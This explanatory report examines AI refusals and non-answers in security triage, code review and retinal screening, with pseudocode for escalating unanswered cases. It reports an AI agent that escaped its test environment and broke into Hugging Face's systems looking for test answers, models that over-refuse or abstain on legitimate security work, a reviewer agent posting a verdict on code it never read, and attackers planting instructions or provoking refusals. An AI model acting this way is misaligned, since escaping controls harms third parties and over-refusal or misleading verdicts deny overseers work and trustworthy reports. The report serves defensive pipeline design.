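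About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals into the tool for submitting a flag, so the software treated each one as a wrong guess and prompted it to continue. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. It would have passed a check that it was responding, or even that it was using the right tool.

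How much refusals understate a model's ability depends on whether they are spread across tasks or concentrated on some of them. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve about 89% of tasks at least once in ten attempts. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, its chance per attempt falls to 14% and its score to about 78%. If it instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, its score falls to about 63%, because repeated attempts don't help on the tasks it refuses. B4's refusals probably clustered to some extent. On seven of ten unsolved tasks that the institute examined closely, B4 made almost no use of the programming tools it would have needed.

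The institute called this a serious fault in its results and concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the work, says that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. In a safety evaluation, mistaking a refusal for inability could lead a government to record a dangerous ability as absent. The analysis did not test which refusals a different prompt would have overcome.

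A developer's filter was part of the problem, along with refusals by the model itself. Of the transcripts from another model, B5, 10% contained a stock refusal phrase, but 31% contained a usage-policy flag from its developer. Running the same model without the developer's filter might have produced quite different results.

Three older models gave up without refusing. In between 20% and 60% of their messages on the unsolved tasks, they wrote that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided, asked for more information, or told the user what to do next. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never wrote such messages, but one of them, B5, still lost much of its work to policy flags.

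### A triage model that was always uncertain

A model can also abstain far too often. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four models an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour", with half an hour of logs from a web server. The logs covered an attack in one version and a quiet period in the other. The model first chose database queries and text searches to run on the logs. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The third call could also ask for one more round of investigation. They ran each model 100 times on each version.

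| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: benign | Attack: uncertain | Quiet: malicious | Quiet: benign | Quiet: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 85% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-5-mini caught the attack every time but never judged the quiet period harmless. In 98 of the 100 quiet runs, it asked for a second round of investigation and was still uncertain afterward. If it treated the invented month of alerts the same way, it would pass all 9,900 harmless ones to people. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* points out this problem for production use in general. The analysts would at least know which 100 alerts to read first. But a team that receives thousands of "uncertain"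 alerts a month will be under pressure to skim them or close them automatically, which would remove any protection the model's caution provides.

Eilertsen and colleagues argue that uncertainty is better than a wrong verdict, and that a good model can clear some alerts and free up analysts' time. GPT-5-mini cleared none, so the second argument does not apply to it. Their accuracy measure counts "uncertain" as an error, which gives GPT-5-mini an average of 50% across the two versions. A program that called every alert malicious would score the same, although it would raise a false alarm on every harmless case.

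The researchers also tested the four models with only a summary of the logs and no tools. According to the paper's table of verdicts, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 attack runs, Claude 3 Haiku in 99 and Qwen3 in 65, and only Gemma called the attack benign every time. The paper's text nevertheless describes all four models as misclassifying the attack as benign, which counts 264 abstentions out of 400 runs as clearances. If a security team's software also treated "uncertain" as benign, it would have closed the case on a real attack.

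Failed tools can cause a similar confusion inside an investigation. A search for failed logins that crashes can leave the next model with the same empty result to summarise as a search that runs and finds none, but only the completed search is evidence that nobody was guessing passwords. Eilertsen and colleagues recorded separately whether each query ran without error and whether it returned any rows, and did the same for the text search. They published the verdicts but no failure rates for the queries, so their results don't show how often a broken search influenced a verdict. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could meet a refusal partway through an incident and report the job as complete. This plausibly extends their findings, but they tested only single exchanges, not agents.

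### What a refusal reveals about the case

The likelihood ratio from the invented month also measures how strongly a refusal indicates that a prompt is dangerous, and RefusalBench reports the rates needed to calculate it for biology prompts. Grok 4.20 refuses at least 95% of dangerous prompts and 3% of harmless ones, so its refusal multiplies the odds that a prompt is dangerous by about 32. Kimi K2.6 also reliably refuses dangerous prompts, but it refuses 91% of harmless ones too, so its refusal multiplies those odds by only 1.04 to 1.1 and is almost no evidence of danger.

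These ratios probably don't apply to a review queue, because in RefusalBench the danger lies in the user's request. A triage program makes the same request every time, and only the attached file changes. A model may react to the request, the general subject or the file's contents, but only a reaction to the contents could separate an attack script from a harmless one.

The meaning of a model's non-answer can also depend on the surrounding software. With tools, GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" in every quiet run and in no attack run, so the answer perfectly indicated a harmless alert. Without tools, it returned "uncertain" in every run of both kinds, so the answer did not distinguish between them. Closing uncertain alerts based on the first result would be rash, because the 200 runs repeated one attack and one quiet period and can't show how the model would treat a different attack.

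Refusals can be more common among real attacks even if the model can't tell which scripts are malicious. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts in the invented month involve a script, and that 50 of these are real attacks. The other 9,000 contain only log entries and include the remaining 50 attacks. Much as in the competition, a model refuses 34% of the script alerts, regardless of what the script does, and none of the others. It therefore refuses 340 alerts, 17 of them real attacks. A refused alert is five times as likely to be a real attack as the average alert in the queue, but no more likely than the average script alert. An analyst who already knows that the alert contains a script therefore learns nothing more from the refusal. If the software closes refused alerts, the team still misses 17 of the 100 attacks.

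## Non-answers in deployed systems

Model tests measure how often models decline a case, but not what a working organisation does next. Some evidence comes from a security team whose AI models refused during an emergency, an automated code reviewer that posted its own failure as a verdict, and eye clinics where software rejects some photographs as unreadable. How quickly people noticed the missing verdict depended largely on whether anyone was waiting for it.

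### A refusal in the middle of an emergency

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

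The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. They wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, when such work usually takes days.

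Lee writes that the models refused, but Hugging Face attributes the failure to the providers' guardrails, which would make these guardrail blocks rather than model refusals. Other accounts differ from Hugging Face's on more important points. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a single unnamed model from one American company, but Hugging Face refers to multiple models and providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face's disclosure does not.

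Forlini also writes that Hugging Face used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to detect the attack. According to the company, a monitoring pipeline that uses language models to sort security signals detected it, and the company used GLM-5.2 afterwards to analyse the log. A refusal during detection could have let the attack continue unseen, but these refusals came when the team already knew about it.

Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, but it detected the intrusion in the same week that it published the disclosure, so the delay was at most a few days and probably much shorter. The team also had to switch to another model during an emergency, which it could do only because it had hardware to run one. The switch kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. However, the replacement did not read everything. In the later technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI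 Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company says that it could decipher "most" of the agent's encrypted payloads.

The largest repair cost seems to have had another cause. Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the team overlooked any damage because of the blocked requests.

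The incident quickly led to an argument about policy. Forlini quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said that the guardrails had impaired defensive security and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious material during an attack. He has a commercial interest in that view because his company's business depends on open models. The disclosure is more cautious and states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The episode does show that a security team can't count on a hosted model to read attack material when needed.

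The team noticed the refusals because it was waiting for the answer. An investigator who asks for a timeline will notice if none arrives. The investigators also knew that an attack had taken place, so even an empty list of findings would have looked wrong.

The company's monitoring pipeline, by contrast, sorts a constant stream of signals, and nobody is waiting for a verdict on any particular one. Lee writes that the agent's early probing appeared as low-confidence signals, each too weak to trigger an escalation. If a safety filter had stopped a model from reading one of them, there would probably have been one fewer warning, and no one would have noticed it was missing. There is no sign that this happened, but the pipeline handles some of the same kind of material that the filters blocked in the log.

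Timing can make such a gap harder to see. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the agent's roughly 17,600 recovered actions by day, and about two-thirds fall on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change helps only with signals the pipeline has read and rated as serious.

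### A breakdown posted as a verdict

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Automated checks then run on the change, and GitHub shows which have passed. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets teams add AI agents to this process, for example to review the change before a person merges it into the main code.

In spring 2026 a developer reported that one such agent had been unable to read the change it was reviewing. The server that connected it to GitHub had crashed, its command-line tool was not logged in, and the repository was private, so a direct web request returned a "not found" error. The agent still posted a comment in the usual verdict format. It requested changes in the verdict line and wrote in the summary that the review "could not complete". The review appeared as passed in the row of checks.

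The agent described its failure accurately, and anyone who read the whole comment would have understood it. But the format included a line for a verdict, and the agent filled it in with the cautious option. A program that read only that line would have recorded a false alarm. If the agent had written "approve" instead, the program would have recorded that the code passed review, even though nobody had read it.

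The pass mark is a separate fault. According to the text beside it, the agent had completed the review and requested changes, so the check apparently passed whenever the agent finished, whatever it had concluded. A programmer could easily take the mark to mean that the code was fine, when in this case it did not even show that the agent had reviewed the code.

This is one developer's report, and outsiders can't check it because the repository and the run are private. The developer did reproduce the agent's comment in full and noted that other pull requests in the same batch had received real reviews that cited specific files and faults. Nothing in the report indicates that faulty code was merged as a result.

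A failure is harder to spot when the system posts nothing than when it leaves a comment, as the agent with the crashed server did. In another case, a review job built on Google's Gemini ran to the end without posting anything. GitHub showed the job as completed, just as it would have if the model had read the code and found nothing to comment on.

GitHub changed its software soon after the report on the crashed server, and probably because of it. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 6 April introduced the `report_incomplete` signal, which lets an agent report that a tool or the infrastructure failed. The signal starts failure handling even if the agent's program exits normally. By October, GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) listed it among the output types that every conforming system must support. The list also has separate types for missing tools and missing data, and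 a `noop` type, presumably for runs with nothing to do.

The agent still has to send the signal. The reviewer in the developer's report could have done so, since it had identified what went wrong. But an agent can't send the signal if it crashes before writing anything or mistakes an empty response for an empty file, so the software around it has to catch those failures. One possible clue is a run that used no tokens, since a model can't read code without using them. GitHub's April update mentions a test workflow that failed twice and used no tokens in one of those runs.

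The same update shows how a monitoring agent can lose information without failing outright. A GitHub agent reads the logs of other agents every day and reports on their problems. Its own log data exceeded the token limit, and it had to make four attempts, each with a smaller request, before the data fit. The final report was presumably based on fewer runs or shorter logs than the agent had first requested. A reader who didn't know this could assume that a report of no problems covered everything in the original request.

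Failures to finish can also affect many reviews at once. On 4 June 2026, GitHub's Copilot code review stopped processing requests properly after its workflow automatically loaded an incompatible version of another program. GitHub (2026) reported that the failure rate returned to normal by 18:55 UTC and that the remaining timed-out work cleared about an hour later. Among other changes, the company promised shorter time limits, faster failure when the review processor can't start, and better monitoring of reviews that don't complete. A programmer who had asked for a review would probably have noticed its absence, as Hugging Face's investigators did, but a team that merges code automatically when no objection appears might not have noticed.

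### What software does when a check gives no result

A system fails open if it lets a case pass when a check breaks, and fails closed if it holds the case until the check has worked. A team may never choose between the two, because its software already has a default.

On GitHub, a team can make a check "required", which should mean that nobody can merge a change until the check has passed. But GitHub's *Status checks* says that a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not prevent a merge, even if it is a required check. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* adds that "neutral" results also count as successful.

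On GitHub, a crashed job can allow a change to merge without the AI reviewer ever receiving it. Suppose one job downloads the changed files and a second, which depends on the first, sends them to the reviewer. Only the second job is a required check. If the download crashes, GitHub skips the second job, and the skipped job might not block the merge.

GitHub's remedy is to set the second job to run whether or not the first succeeded. The reviewer then starts, but it may find no files to read. Unless its program treats missing files as an error, it could return an empty list of findings.

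When GitHub skips an entire workflow (a set of jobs) instead of a single job, the effect is the opposite, because the required check stays "pending" and blocks the merge. GitHub may skip a workflow because a team has set it to run only for changes in a certain folder. Blocking the merge is a safe default but an irritating one, since it can hold up a correction to a help page that the check was never meant to cover. GitHub advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped. A team that follows this advice by simply dropping the requirement will avoid the needless delays but also lose the block in cases where the check mattered.

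According to CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company, which runs automated tests, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. In 2025 it chose the stricter option of not reporting them at all, so that a required check has to run and pass before anyone can merge.

A system may detect a problem and still display it as a pass. In January 2026 a contributor to WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, pointed out that its testing system classed infrastructure problems as warnings and gave warnings the same icon as passes. He argued that infrastructure problems should count as failures. Harness, which sells an AI code reviewer, gives missing verdicts a separate state. In its *GitHub results, comments, and checks*, "error" means that the reviewer produced no verdict on a criterion. However, a check that is still running also appears as "error"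 when another program queries its state, so that program can't determine whether to wait or alert someone.

| Situation | Default result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub: a condition skips a required job | "Success" | Fails open |
| GitHub: a required job is skipped because an earlier job failed | Skipped, may not block | Can fail open |
| GitHub: a filter skips a whole required workflow | "Pending" | Fails closed |
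| GitHub: a check times out | Usually needs a person's attention | Usually fails closed |
| CircleCI: a required job is skipped | No status sent | Fails closed |
| WebKit: infrastructure trouble, before the proposed fix | Pass icon | Looks like a pass |
| Harness: no verdict on a criterion | "error" | Kept apart from a pass |

Guardrail software, which checks what an AI agent is about to do, can also hide an AI reviewer's findings. GitHub's gateway for agents follows a principle its specification calls "Fail-Secure By Default", rejecting an operation if the input is invalid or an error occurs. That is sensible when the operation would delete a file or send a message. But an AI reviewer's operation may be a comment reporting a serious bug. If the gateway rejects the comment because its format is wrong, the pull request shows no bug. A gateway that fails closed for the agent's action could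 therefore fail open for the code, unless the rejection also makes the review's check fail.

Monitoring tools need a rule for data that stop arriving. In Prometheus, a widely used open-source system, an alert fires when a query finds data that meet some condition, such as more than ten errors in five minutes. If the monitored program stops reporting, the query finds nothing, so the alert doesn't fire, and one that was already active can clear. Teams have to write a separate rule to detect missing data. Amazon's CloudWatch has a safer default, which moves an alarm with no data into a third state called "insufficient data". Teams can also set it to treat missing data as good, which fails open, or as bad.

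Failing closed would hold all 500 unanswered alerts in the hypothetical month, including 470 harmless ones. But failing open has become riskier because malware authors have begun to provoke refusals on purpose, as Schneier reported in June 2026.

### Photographs that software cannot grade

Untreated diabetic damage to the retina can cause blindness, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to find the damage early. AI systems now grade some of these photographs, but they can't grade one that is too dark or blurred. Medical screening had rules for unreadable images long before AI, and the usual rule is to fail closed. England's national programme, for example, sends people whose photographs can't be graded for an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

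In the best-known study of this problem in practice, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using a Google system in eleven clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Google had designed it to require high-quality images, but the nurses were photographing many patients quickly, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly.

Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable image had to see an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they spent time retaking pictures. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared it would cause the patients needless hardship. These patients never entered the system, so they could not appear in its records as unanswered cases.

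The researchers later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the ungradable images alongside the patients' records and decided who needed to travel. A person still checked each of these images before anyone treated the patient as healthy, but the process was much less of a burden on the patient.

Those figures describe an early deployment. In a larger Thai study, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, the programme referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients. That figure combines suspected disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people had to see a specialist only because the software could not read their photographs. A hospital would need a separate count for each reason to know whether a better camera would reduce its referrals.

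Clinics can also reduce the number of ungradable images. In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system that American regulators authorised for this kind of screening, the software gave a result for about 96% of the participants whose disease status the researchers could establish. Staff retook poor photographs and used drops to widen the pupil when necessary. The trial counted people after repeated attempts and the Thai study counted single images, so the gap between 4% and 21% is weak evidence of which system was better.

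An ungradable photograph can also be a sign of eye disease. A cataract, which clouds the lens and is more common in people with diabetes, can blur the picture of the retina behind it. The patient may need treatment for the cataract even if the retina is healthy, so it would be a mistake to close the case without checking both the lens and the retina.

A referral protects the patient only if the patient attends. Suppose that a fifth of people with retinal disease have ungradable photographs and are referred to specialists, that the software catches 90% of the others, and that the specialists catch everyone they see. If all the patients referred for ungradable photographs attend, the programme finds 92% of those with disease. If half attend, it finds 82%, and if none do, 72%. The software's results would be the same in all three cases, and so would the records of a clinic that recorded only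 its referrals.

In these clinics, a missing grade is hard to overlook at first because the patient is in the room expecting a result and the software has a category for images it can't read. The danger comes after the patient has gone home with an appointment, when nobody at the clinic is still waiting for a result.

### Non-answers that leave no record

These cases are known because a missing verdict disrupted someone's work. Hugging Face's investigators needed a timeline, the developer could compare a strange comment with normal ones, and the Thai nurses had to tell patients they would need another appointment. When software stores a refusal as an empty list and an analyst closes the alert, work continues normally and nobody sees a problem to report.

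If the alert was a real attack, the team may discover the intrusion by other means weeks later and trace it to the closed alert. The investigation could then blame the analyst, much as Karraz and Shahin warn could happen to doctors. To find the refusal, investigators would need the provider's original reply, which the pipeline may have discarded when it stored the empty list. Ordinary records can also expire. For example, GitHub archives data from its checks after 400 days and permanently deletes it ten days later.

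The public record will therefore overrepresent refusals that interrupted someone. Suppose an industry has 1,000 non-answers in a month, of which 50 stop a person who is waiting and 950 pass through automated queues. If people report one in ten of the interruptions and none of the rest, five reports will appear. All five will describe delay and frustration, and a reader could reasonably conclude that refusals are mainly a nuisance to the people who use these tools.

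None of the cases here includes a confirmed attack, software bug or eye disease that went undetected because someone counted a non-answer as a clean result. We would expect this whether hidden false negatives were rare or were common but unnoticed. More incident reports won't show which is true, but random audits of closed non-answers could.

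## How a pipeline should escalate an unexplained non-answer

To escalate a case, a pipeline only has to detect that the model returned no verdict and hold the case until another model or a person has examined it. The reason for the missing verdict isn't required, but it is useful because it affects whether a retry is likely to work and how soon someone should look. If the provider gives no reason, the software can record "unknown" and still escalate the case.

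### The procedure in ten lines

This pseudocode handles one case. Here `p` is the chance that the case contains a real problem, and `e` is the chance that a reviewer would catch it.

```
case.status = "not examined"
for reviewer in [main_model, main_model, fallback]:
    if reviewer already failed on this case and a retry is unlikely to help: skip
    reply = run(reviewer, case)            # errors and timeouts count as replies
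    kind, reason = classify(reply)         # "unknown" if there is no reason
    save(case, reviewer, kind, reason, reply)
    if kind == "verdict": case.status = reply.verdict; stop the loop
if case.status == "not examined":
    send_to_person(case, priority = p * e * cost_of_miss / cost_of_review)
allow closure only if case.status == "clear" or a person has signed the case off
```

The triage program marks every case "not examined" at the start, unlike the program that stored the blocked alert as an empty list. Only a complete verdict can change that status, so the case stays open if the triage program crashes halfway through. A reply counts as a verdict only if it ended normally, contains an explicit "clear" or "flagged", and covers every file in the case.

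The program also saves the original reply so an investigator can reconstruct what happened. Anthropic warns that the wording of its refusal explanations can change, so software should display that text to people rather than search it for keywords.

Programmers may be tempted to replace a missing answer with a plausible value. In the experiments for *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), the software retried failed requests and, if they kept failing, reused the previous estimate. In one trial, about 38% of the values were reused estimates. The researchers had logged the replacements, so they could check whether these affected the main results. A triage program that reused verdicts without logging the reuse could give a new version of a file the verdict on the old one.

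Retries help with temporary faults. If a server fails on 5% of requests at random, one retry leaves 0.25% of cases without an answer. Retries recover few refusals. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually declined both wordings of the same question. Repeated attempts can also look like misuse. Anthropic bills for some refusals to discourage attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. When a refusal is categorized as a request for the model's internal reasoning, the company advises changing the prompt instead of retrying. It also recommends resetting the conversation after a refusal.

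A pipeline should also limit how many times a model can abstain on the same case. If a model abstains four times and returns "clear" on the fifth attempt, the case is probably still hard, but a program that keeps only the last reply will record it as an ordinary "clear".

A team can follow the last line of the pseudocode without examining every case. If a manager decides that some unanswered cases aren't worth reviewing, a person signs off on a policy that marks them "closed unexamined", and the team counts them separately from cases that a model cleared.

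### Tests on security alerts

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested several of its parts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents had to search the logs and then escalate or dismiss each alert. The researchers tried five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

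The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design, ReAct, chooses each search after seeing the results of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records accounted for 211 of the 602 missed attacks. They also produced 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts, so the practice would look reliable to a team that checked only overall accuracy.

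Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that records separately whether a search found something, ran and found nothing, or failed to run. AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a search complete enough to justify closing it. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

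This is the best available evidence for the procedure, but it doesn't show which part of AIDA made the difference. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 93% of attacks, the same as the full system. In the main test, the deciding agent overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them false alarms. The improvement in attacks caught must therefore have come mostly from how the first agent searched and what it accepted as evidence. AIDA's handling of empty searches was barely tested, since only ten of its attack investigations included one. It missed the attack in four of those ten.

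The alerts were also easy to separate in hindsight. Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught slightly more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. However, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with a wider range of attacks.

In the study, asking a model to check its own work in the same conversation did more harm than good. One self-checking design corrected 16 wrong decisions but spoiled 79 right ones. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. Trying a different design is more promising, because the best of the five caught only 60% of the attacks, while 88% were caught by at least one. Escalating every alert that any of the five flagged would have sent 342 alerts to people,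 143 of them harmless. The fallback in the pseudocode should therefore start a new conversation, preferably with a different way of investigating.

*WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis, tested a triage agent that can return "needs human review" as a separate verdict. The agent did so for 32 of 60 real alerts. Analysts had chosen which alerts to submit, so the share could be much larger or smaller on a full queue. A second agent challenged 35 of the verdicts but never changed the category. The thesis reports how satisfied analysts were but not how many attacks the agent missed. Zane distinguishes a failed tool from an investigation that finds too little evidence, but all 51 full investigations ran to completion, so the evaluation did not test what happens after a failure.

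### When a review is worth its cost

Let M be the cost of missing a real problem and R the cost of a review. Closing a case unexamined costs p × M on average. Reviewing it costs R plus the cost of the problems that the reviewer fails to catch, p × (1 − e) × M. Review is therefore cheaper when

p × e × M > R

For the 500 unanswered alerts in the invented month, p is 6% and e is 90%, so a review is worthwhile if a miss would be worse than spending the time needed for about 18.5 reviews. At 20 minutes per review, that is about six hours of an analyst's time, and almost any successful intrusion would be worse than losing those hours.

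| Alerts to review | Chance of a real attack | Share that reviewers catch | A review pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unanswered alerts | 6% | 90% | 18.5 reviews |
| The same, with the rough estimate for a deferral message | 6% | 76% | 22 reviews |
| The same, with the rough estimate for a blank screen | 6% | 55% | 30 reviews |
| Guardrail blocks only | 26% | 90% | 4.3 reviews |
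| Timeouts only | 1% | 90% | 111 reviews |
| Alerts the model cleared | 0.04% | 90% | 2,500 reviews |

A team can estimate p from a random audit of its own unanswered cases or from a likelihood ratio it has measured. Until it has either, it can use the usual rate of real problems for that type of alert, but it should never use the rate among cleared alerts.

When a non-answer has no explanation, the pipeline must set its priority using information that doesn't depend on the model, such as the original detector's severity rating or the importance of the affected machine. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) recommends a similar check even when the model does answer, with automatic escalation if a separate anomaly score is high but the model's severity rating is low.

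A refusal can also raise a item's priority. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* argues that a guardrail's reaction can point defenders to a real issue. How much weight a refusal deserves depends on its category. Anthropic says it bills for refusals in the categories where it measures few false positives, and "cyber" isn't one of them, so a cyber refusal may well be a false alarm.

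The cost rule considers each case alone, so it can recommend more reviews than a team has time for. Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem on social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook reports having about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to decide which posts a person reviews. When many borderline posts arrive at once, the queue grows and harmful posts stay up while they wait for review. When few arrive, reviewers have spare time, but the threshold still keeps other doubtful posts from them.

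Lykouris and Weng's rule adjusts to the length of the queue. It sends a post to a person if

weight × expected harm per period × lifetime of the post > number of similar posts waiting

The expected harm is the harm that is likely to remain after the AI has made its best guess. In the worst case, if a pipeline relies only on AI or only on people, the average excess loss grows in proportion to how long posts stay relevant. Under this rule, the loss grows at most with the square root of that time, so posts that stay relevant 100 times as long cause at most about ten times the loss. Proofs and simulations support these results, but the model assumes that reviewers always judge correctly.

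Prioritizing alerts can make a large difference even without this algorithm. Suppose reviewers can handle only 300 of the 500 unanswered alerts, which consist of 100 guardrail blocks, 26 of them real attacks, and 400 timeouts, 4 of them real attacks. They would find about 16 attacks if they worked in random order and about 25 if they started with the blocks. The 200 alerts left over would then all be timeouts, which are also the easiest to retry automatically.

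An attacker could flood the queue to stop alerts from being escalated. Sending 2,000 harmless scripts that triggered refusals would lower the share of real attacks among unanswered alerts from 6% to 1.2% and raise the break-even cost from 18.5 to 93 reviews. A program that recalculated p automatically might then stop escalating. A team should therefore treat a sudden rise in refusals as an alert and calculate p separately for each source. Reviewers could also handle near-identical files as a group, although an attacker might hide one real attack among the copies.

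Unanswered cases need their own queue, because sending them to the queue for confirmed problems can also overload it. *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting patient safety events, includes 257 uncertain cases that should go to a human reviewer. Some models marked many of them as reportable instead, which the researchers warn would overwhelm the staff who handle real reports.

### Choosing a fallback model

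Anthropic has a setting that runs the fallback for some refusals. It reruns the refused request on another Claude model, which Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal, and the reply includes the name of the model that answered. The setting covers only refusals by safety classifiers, so the pipeline still has to handle timeouts and server errors. If the fallback model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal back. An attack that set off hundreds of similar alerts at once could easily cause such an overload.

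After a refusal, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a pipeline reviews many alerts in one conversation, a single refusal could send all the later alerts to a model that may be less capable. Giving each alert its own conversation should avoid this.

A fallback that never refuses can still miss most attacks. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models on 300 alerts, including 54 from attacks. Qwen3.5 9B caught 93% of the attacks, GPT-OSS 120B caught 61% and Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9%. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 but also raised about 31 false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B had the best overall result despite being one of the two smallest models, so size is a poor guide to performance. A team that used the small Llama model as its fallback would get a verdict on almost every refused alert, but most of the attacks would be marked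 "clear", and no rule about missing verdicts would catch these errors.

A team can also use the cost rule to decide whether to close alerts that a fallback clears. Suppose a fallback reviews the 500 unanswered alerts and flags 60, of which 20 are real attacks. It clears 340, including 5 real attacks, and gives no verdict on the other 100, which include another 5. People would then examine 160 alerts instead of 500. Of the cleared alerts, 1.5% are real, so reviewing them is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 76 reviews. A team might let the fallback close alerts from ordinary laptops but have people check the ones it clears from the main servers.

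A fallback without safeguards also needs limits on what it can do, because the files and logs it reviews may contain instructions that an attacker wrote for the model. Zane removes suspicious content from fields that could carry such instructions and restricts their length. The fallback should also be allowed to return a verdict but not to run commands, send messages or close cases.

### Controlling the model or applying for access

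Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that defenders should have the final say over what their AI may do. It calls the work they lose to refusals a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by choosing models that don't refuse. A security team could run a model on its own hardware, but buying the processors can take months and few teams have the necessary specialists. It could rent dedicated capacity, but this is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring back the provider's filters. Talos also suggests that organisations in the same industry could pay for a shared model, though they would have to agree on rules and might all need it during the same attack.

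Talos's most practical proposal is a gateway that sends refused requests to a smaller model under the team's control. Talos says this guarantees a response but accepts that keeping the two models' judgements consistent is difficult. The results from the open-weight models suggest this difficulty could be serious. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells equipment for running AI in-house, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

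As another solution, AI companies relax some safeguards for defenders whose identity they have checked. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* aims to reduce friction for defenders but still prohibits creating malware, stealing data and unauthorised testing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less legitimate security work than the standard GPT-5.4. It can also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps with examining malware.

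Verified access lets a team keep using a strong model, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw its permission. That permission covers security work on an organisation's own systems, so a company that reviews alerts for clients can't assume that it qualifies. In July 2026 the program also required data retention, which some organisations' contracts may forbid. The October announcement lists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Haiku 5.5, which also has safety classifiers, so a team that uses Haiku for bulk triage may get no benefit.

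Most teams would do best to apply for verified access to their main model and keep a modest fallback that they control and have tested. Verified access should reduce refusals on everyday alerts, and the fallback would still work during an outage or after a suspension. Talos is right that a team shouldn't have to look for a replacement model during an attack. Its broader case against outside safeguards is weaker, because the attacker in its main example, the Hugging Face intrusion, was an AI agent with reduced refusals.

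### What the reviewer sees

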